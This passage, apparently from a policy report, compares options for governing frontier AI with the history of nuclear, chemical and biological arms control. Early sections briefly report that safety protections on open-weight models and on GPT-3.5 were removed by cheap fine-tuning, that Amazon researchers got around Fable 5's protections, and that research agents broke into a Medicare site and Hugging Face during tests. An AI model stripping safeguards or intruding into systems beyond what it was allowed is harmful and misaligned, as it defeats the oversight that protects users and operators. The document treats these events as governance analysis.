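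But ten days later the same administration restricted two of the most capable American models on security grounds and asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). So a government that dislikes regulation can still act against its own companies once it is alarmed. These measures limited who could use the models, though, and as Chatham House points out, restricting a model just before release does not slow down the development of the next one.

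### What a regulator can reach

An Australian regulator has no authority to inspect a laboratory in California. After an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare site, Australian officials therefore depended on the company and the American authorities to learn what had happened inside OpenAI.

How much this matters depends partly on how a company distributes its model. OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep theirs on servers in the United States, and customers elsewhere send requests and receive answers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that these customers get access to the model's abilities but not the model itself. The company can withdraw that access in minutes, and the American government can order it to.

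Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The developer's government can ban further downloads from domestic servers, but copies elsewhere will keep working. Gomes (2026) therefore argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions by any single country are unlikely to contain such models. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, including many modified versions of earlier models, and the smaller ones could run on ordinary computers.

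Users can also remove a model's protections. Gomes reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. This is a problem for regulators who use training compute to decide which models to supervise. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Removing the protections takes very few operations by comparison, so the person who makes the model dangerous can fall below every threshold. Researchers have done much the same to a closed model, GPT-3.5, with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's own retraining service, though OpenAI could at least have closed the account.

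Neither a national regulator nor an international body can recall a model once it has been downloaded. An international body could help only beforehand, by getting states to agree on which models their companies should not release. Such an agreement would have some value, since a single country that permits a release undoes the restraint of all the others. But Gomes also warns that restrictions can make the risk less visible, as people turn to smuggled chips or unmonitored providers. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months.

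The main reply to the argument from reach is that a regulator would need to reach very few places. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the number of companies that matter at five to ten. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

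Two national regimes could therefore cover most frontier development. Washington and Beijing would each require tests and good security from their own companies, with inspectors who speak the language and courts that can enforce an order. Each would do this for its own protection, as in the example where the catastrophe causes a loss of 200. Neither would have to negotiate a treaty or let foreign inspectors near military secrets. If a model escaped from a company's control, the government best placed to stop it would already have the legal power to do so.

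Countries without frontier developers could protect themselves by setting rules for their own markets. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the EU's AI Act applies to companies inside and outside the bloc that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on its market. A company that wants European customers has to comply, and may find it simpler to build one version for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and it has worked for products from chemicals to privacy settings.

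This case would probably be decisive for ordinary products, but it has some gaps for frontier AI. Market rules apply when a company sells something, and the European Commission says the AI Act does not cover research and development before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were research models in a test, so the Act would have given European regulators little power over that test. A country with a small market has even less leverage, since a company can decline to sell there.

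The figures on concentration also describe the data centres needed to train and serve models on a large scale, so they are a much weaker guide to where people can run a finished model. Gomes cites a Stanford University finding that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Regulation in two countries might control who builds frontier AI but still leave last year's frontier models available to almost everyone.

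The largest gap in national regulation is that it gives the American and Chinese governments no way to verify each other's claims. If China announced that it had halted a dangerous training run, American officials would have to rely on their spies to check, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with an American announcement. That may be tolerable for criminal misuse, because each government wants to stop its own criminals anyway. But national regulation does little to reassure a government that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, because the rival's regulator is part of the rival government.

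### Military and national-security exclusions

Much of the law on AI leaves out the uses most likely to worry another state. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a similar exclusion in its convention on AI. Under Article 3, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. An AI system that sorted missile warnings for a nuclear command would fall outside both texts.

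The AI Act's exclusions are narrower than they first appear. The word "exclusively" means a company cannot escape the rules for a general-purpose model by selling it to an army as well as to hospitals. Verfassungsblog adds that other laws may limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing. The gap exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU legislators could not simply have taken it over.

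These laws leave out military AI, but armies still have to follow the laws of war, and parliaments and defence ministries can set their own rules for testing weapons. A well-run ministry has strong reasons to set such rules, because an unreliable system endangers the country's own soldiers first.

When a national regulator oversees military uses of AI, the government is supervising itself. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the department could use its models (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). According to Chatham House, a directive of 5 June then told American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. There are reasonable arguments for this policy, including that elected officials, not companies, should decide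 how a country defends itself. But a civilian regulator in the same government would struggle to impose the limits that Anthropic sought. Even careful internal rules at the Pentagon would not reassure Beijing, because it cannot see whether anyone follows them.

An international institution would not necessarily fill the gap. The Council of Europe's convention is an international treaty, and the states that negotiated it left defence out. The same governments would probably be just as reluctant to show their military systems to inspectors. Because today's civilian rules exclude defence, extending them to more countries would barely affect military AI. Military AI would need a separate arrangement, perhaps only an agreement between the few states concerned.

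### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected partners, who were using it to find and repair flaws in their software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's protections, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury secretary about it, according to Rasser.

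The order came on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

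The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

It is hard to judge from outside whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result. The order did lead the company to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

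Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in these tests. Anthropic's older models also stayed available abroad. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did not stop anyone from getting access to the ability described in Amazon's report, but it did cut users off from everything else the two models could do.

The way officials reached the decision is easier to criticise. In July, the head of American export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). The legal basis was doubtful too. Export controls normally apply when something leaves the country or when a foreigner receives the technology itself, but Fable 5 users received only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model.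 The letter also covered citizens of every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China.

Other governments could do little except ask the United States for access. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early in June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. EU officials then raised the matter with the White House because the company could not help them (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the G7 summit on 17 June, French President Macron led talks on access to the most advanced models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg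 Law, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

The restrictions also harmed security. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift them within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's protections before launch, but the order made no exception for foreign safety institutes. Chatham House argues that shutting them out weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

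Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. Within hours of a letter from one government, nobody in the world could use two leading models. No international body has comparable power. If the flaw had been as bad as officials feared, the speed would have benefited every country, and waiting for fifteen Security Council members to agree could have been disastrous.

The shutdown also shows how little influence other countries have over a decision that affects them. They had no warning, no explanation and no way to object, and the United States could offer its allies all three by agreement. They may have needed these more than a vote at the UN. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, has emergency powers less drastic than a complete shutdown, and lets allies recognise one another's reviews. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be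 able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law. On this view, the shutdown was bad national regulation, and the remedy is to improve that regulation.

That would help Canada and France more than Kenya or Brazil, which may not be on the list of trusted partners, and it would do nothing for relations with China. It would also depend on each new administration in Washington keeping the arrangement.

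Allies want more AI capacity of their own. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". The European Commission had already proposed, on 3 June, to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and Nolan describes a German member of the European Parliament calling for a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom to share compute. If these plans succeed, more countries will have frontier developers, and regulating only those in the United States and China will cover a smaller share of them. A national government that uses its power over AI without consulting others may therefore weaken the case for leaving AI to national governments.

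### What international rules would need from regulators

Even with a strong international institution, national regulators would do most of the work. Belfield puts domestic regulation first, and an international agency would harmonise and monitor it only afterwards. The domestic regulation has four parts, and each starts with reporting and becomes stricter as models become more capable.

Companies would first notify the regulator before a very large training run. When Belfield wrote in 2024, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations, which he expected to rise so that it caught only a few models. Later the company would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission, as it would for a rocket launch. It would also have to protect the trained model from theft. No company in 2024 had security that was likely to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees,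 let alone a foreign intelligence service.

Regulators would also audit the largest data centres for undeclared training runs. One proposed method is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that a chip is doing other work, and the auditor can detect this without seeing the work itself. Finally, independent testers would examine each finished model, and the regulator could block its release. Governments could enforce all this by denying advanced chips to companies that did not comply.

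Requiring permission to release a model would not have prevented the incidents of July 2026, because OpenAI's agents were research models still in testing. Rules on how companies isolate and monitor their tests would have been more useful. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and acknowledges that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms change that. The scheme would not catch someone who removed the protections from an open-weight model at home.

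An international agency would still need national regulation. IAEA inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material that a national authority keeps, rather than measuring every gram in the country themselves. They can do this because the state has made those accounts compulsory. The American executive order of June 2026 only asks companies to submit their models for testing, so if a company declined, an inspector would have no test results to check.

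## What happened when states tried to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together?

States have put dangerous technologies under international control before, with mixed results. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, and states have destroyed every declared stockpile of chemical weapons. But North Korea built a bomb after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. How well these methods worked on weapons does not settle whether they would suit AI.

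### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how to keep other countries from building them. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium plants would already be most of the way to a bomb and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small quantities, under licence. Violations would be easy to recognise, because any government running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the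 rules whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and demanded that no state be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the control system was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, and work out controls later.

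The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons each put the greater risk on the other side. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and drop its bomb project while the Americans were still armed, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

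Historians and policy researchers differ over why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, blames Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. Stalin might have rejected even fairer terms, because he was already pursuing a bomb with the help of spies inside the American project and would still have had to let foreigners run nuclear plants in a closed country.

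Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. For a few years, powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next attempt was more modest. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Its job was to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not turn this help to military use. States kept their own plants and the IAEA inspected them, which was close to the arrangement Lilienthal's panel had thought too weak.

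The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made such inspection a general duty for countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could expect help with it. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

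Countries without nuclear weapons have complained ever since that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, but none of the five has disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it.

Even so, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, because some members, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection, and many others did not want nuclear weapons or could not build them.

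Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting their own. The two sides had no such shared interest in 1946, when one had the bomb and the other was still trying to build one.

### How safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty has to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The country then declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare each design with the actual building to learn where material could enter or leave.

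The next step resembles a stocktake in a shop. The operator divides a plant into areas and keeps accounts for each one, and the IAEA checks whether they add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator measures 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken the missing plutonium, but inspectors have to judge whether material stuck in the pipes and normal measurement error could explain the gap.

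The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent reaches the threshold, because it contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Some critics consider the thresholds too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

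The IAEA's detection goals cover speed as well as quantity. A state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. The goal for low-enriched uranium is a year, because it needs much more processing.

Accounting alone is not precise enough for the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, operated nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000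 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a discrepancy, they ask the state to explain it and can request a special inspection of places it did not declare. If the answers are not good enough, the director general reports to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can vote that the state is in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action, however strong the inspectors' findings are.

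### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

In 1990 Iraq appeared to be a treaty member in good standing. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear site, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared, but their checks did not cover what it had left out. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site, which the inspectors did not visit, and the government was building larger plants elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspectors, who then uncovered the programme and dismantled it over the following years.

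The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. States that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline to join.

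Governments may not believe inspectors even when inspections improve. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted its programme.

South Africa is the best example of verified disarmament. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors went through years of production records, visited the former weapons sites and found no sign that the government was holding material back. The work was laborious, but the government answered questions that Iraq would have avoided, because it wanted other countries to believe it had disarmed.

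North Korea shows that the IAEA can detect cheating and still fail to stop it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several occasions, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994, but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

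The IAEA raised the alarm thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since 2006, but North Korea has kept building weapons. In 2024, Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. The Council suspended the sanctions under a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

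On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA has still not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

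The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Nuclear sites also came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and at a Security Council meeting in October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*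 (2026).

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the lack of inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, and Grossi has told the board that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the strikes have made safe access "materially impossible". He says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. Iran's president says the country will accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

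Iran is still obliged to admit inspectors even though its plants are damaged. But the IAEA knew the size and location of the uranium stockpile far better before the bombing than after it, and a government that expects further strikes has a reason to keep that location secret. Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty altogether and submitted a bill to do so in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

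On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China say the referral has no legal basis. Later that month, the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel on the Iran sanctions, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members had voted for it (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The Council's sanctions committee was already paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

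The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in both 2006 and 2026. Russia and China supported sanctions in 2006, but in 2026 they oppose them. Other things had also changed, most importantly that Iran had been bombed, but the comparison suggests that the effect of a referral depends on the permanent members' willingness to act on it.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every member to give up chemical weapons and destroy its stocks, with no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

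Chemical weapons are difficult to define because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers also use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, in a quantity that fits that purpose. It also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists. Nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, face the tightest limits, while phosgene is on the list with the loosest limits.

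Members declare their weapons and the industrial plants that make or use more than set amounts of listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and visit a selection of the plants. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, partly so that inspectors could work without learning trade secrets.

Eight states declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. Even a willing and wealthy state needed decades to burn or neutralise old weapons safely and win over the people who lived nearby. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of a whole class of weapons under international inspection.

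The convention allows challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that accused another and found nothing would embarrass itself, and might face a challenge in return. It might also have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to tell.

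Syria put the convention under the most strain. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation shipped them out of the country during the civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces kept using chlorine as a weapon, and in 2017 they attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

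International investigators named the Syrian government as responsible for that attack, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's membership rights. President Bashar al-Assad still did not hand over the remaining weapons.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to help the inspectors, whose legal powers were much the same as before. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared Assad-era bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta (2026) reports in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* that the authorities destroyed a first chemical missile in November, with OPCW inspectors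 verifying the work.

Russia's case raises doubts about how much international verification proves. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. A few months later, someone used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blames the Russian state, which denies it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain never asked for a challenge inspection, which would have had little chance of finding the small amount of poison needed to kill one person.

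### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no independent body to inspect its 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they added little to nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, which officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the large city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientists who defected described the programme to Western governments from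 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Other states had failed to establish the truth for well over a decade after the leak.

Biological material is harder to inspect than nuclear material. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. A few cells can also multiply into a dangerous quantity, so inspectors have no threshold amount to track like the 8 kg used for plutonium.

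Even so, inspectors with enough power have uncovered a biological weapons programme at least once. In the 1990s, UN inspectors compared Iraq's records with those of foreign suppliers and found that it had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. But the inspectors worked under Security Council orders in a defeated country, with rights that no state has accepted voluntarily.

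Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from relevant laboratories, provided for visits and investigations, and created an organisation to carry them out. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a state determined to cheat, while their visits would expose commercial secrets and American biodefence research. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and show inspectors where to look more closely. Both claims are plausible, but neither was tested because the protocol was never adopted.

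A working group of members is now trying again. In August 2026 it held the second-last session of a four-year process, with only five days left to negotiate its final report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including compliance and verification, and goes to a review conference in 2027. Delegates have made progress on a body to track scientific developments but remain divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. In December Guterres told the group that the convention still offered no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

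### Supplier export controls

States that make sensitive goods have also tried to keep them from reaching weapons programmes. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada, the United States and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The Australia Group began coordinating controls on chemical exports in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. It later added biological goods. Members of each group agree on which goods to list and on conditions for selling them, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

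Export controls mostly delay weapons programmes. Iran had trouble getting the special steel and carbon fibre it needed for advanced centrifuges, but it still installed thousands of simpler ones. A delay can be valuable if diplomats use the time to negotiate, as they did before the 2015 deal. Controls also produce evidence, since a refused order or a strange purchase can reveal what a state is trying to build.

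Export controls fail when buyers find a supplier outside the system or hide what a product is for. Iraq bought much of the equipment for its secret nuclear programme from Western companies, which led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add dual-use goods to its lists in 1992. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network used workshops and front companies in several countries, so no single export authority saw the whole operation.

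Countries outside the supplier groups often regard them as a cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both promise access to technology for peaceful purposes, yet suppliers decide among themselves which countries to trust with it. In 2008, after pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members conduct nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to technology had reason to question what they had gained.

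### Conditions that went with success

The approaches differ most in who can inspect and what happens after a violation.

| Approach | What it controls | Who inspects | Who enforces | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Uranium and all dangerous nuclear plants | An international authority that would also own and run them | The UN, with no veto over punishment | The Soviet Union refused it |
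| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons | IAEA | Security Council, after a report from the IAEA's board | Iraq's secret plants, North Korea's bomb, Iran's missing uranium |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals held as weapons, and plants that could make them | OPCW | Members can suspend a state's rights and refer grave cases to the UN | Syria's attacks and hidden stocks, the Novichok attack |
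| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological agents and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Nobody | Security Council, after a complaint | The Soviet programme |
| Supplier groups | Exports of sensitive materials and equipment | No international body; national officials check licences | Each exporting government | Iraq's purchases, Khan's network |

The great powers agreed in most of the cases where a reluctant state gave up at least part of a weapons program. They jointly imposed inspections on Iraq in 1991, and the United States and Russia arranged the removal of Syria's declared chemicals in 2013. When they disagreed, investigations and sanctions monitoring lost support even where the evidence was good. Agreement was not sufficient, though, since North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions backed by Russia and China.

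Arms control was also more likely to succeed when a government saw little use for the weapon or wanted to prove that it had given it up, most clearly in South Africa. By the end of the Cold War, both superpowers saw their ageing chemical stocks as a burden, which made it easier to agree to destroy them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have not come to see their nuclear weapons this way, and no treaty has made them give those weapons up.

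Inspectors did best when they had something physical they could count and the right to look beyond what a state had declared. In 1992, they found that North Korea had given false figures for its plutonium. Iraq's accounts of its declared material were accurate, so checking them did not reveal its secret plants. The value of having a physical bottleneck to monitor is one reason the AI debate pays so much attention to chips.

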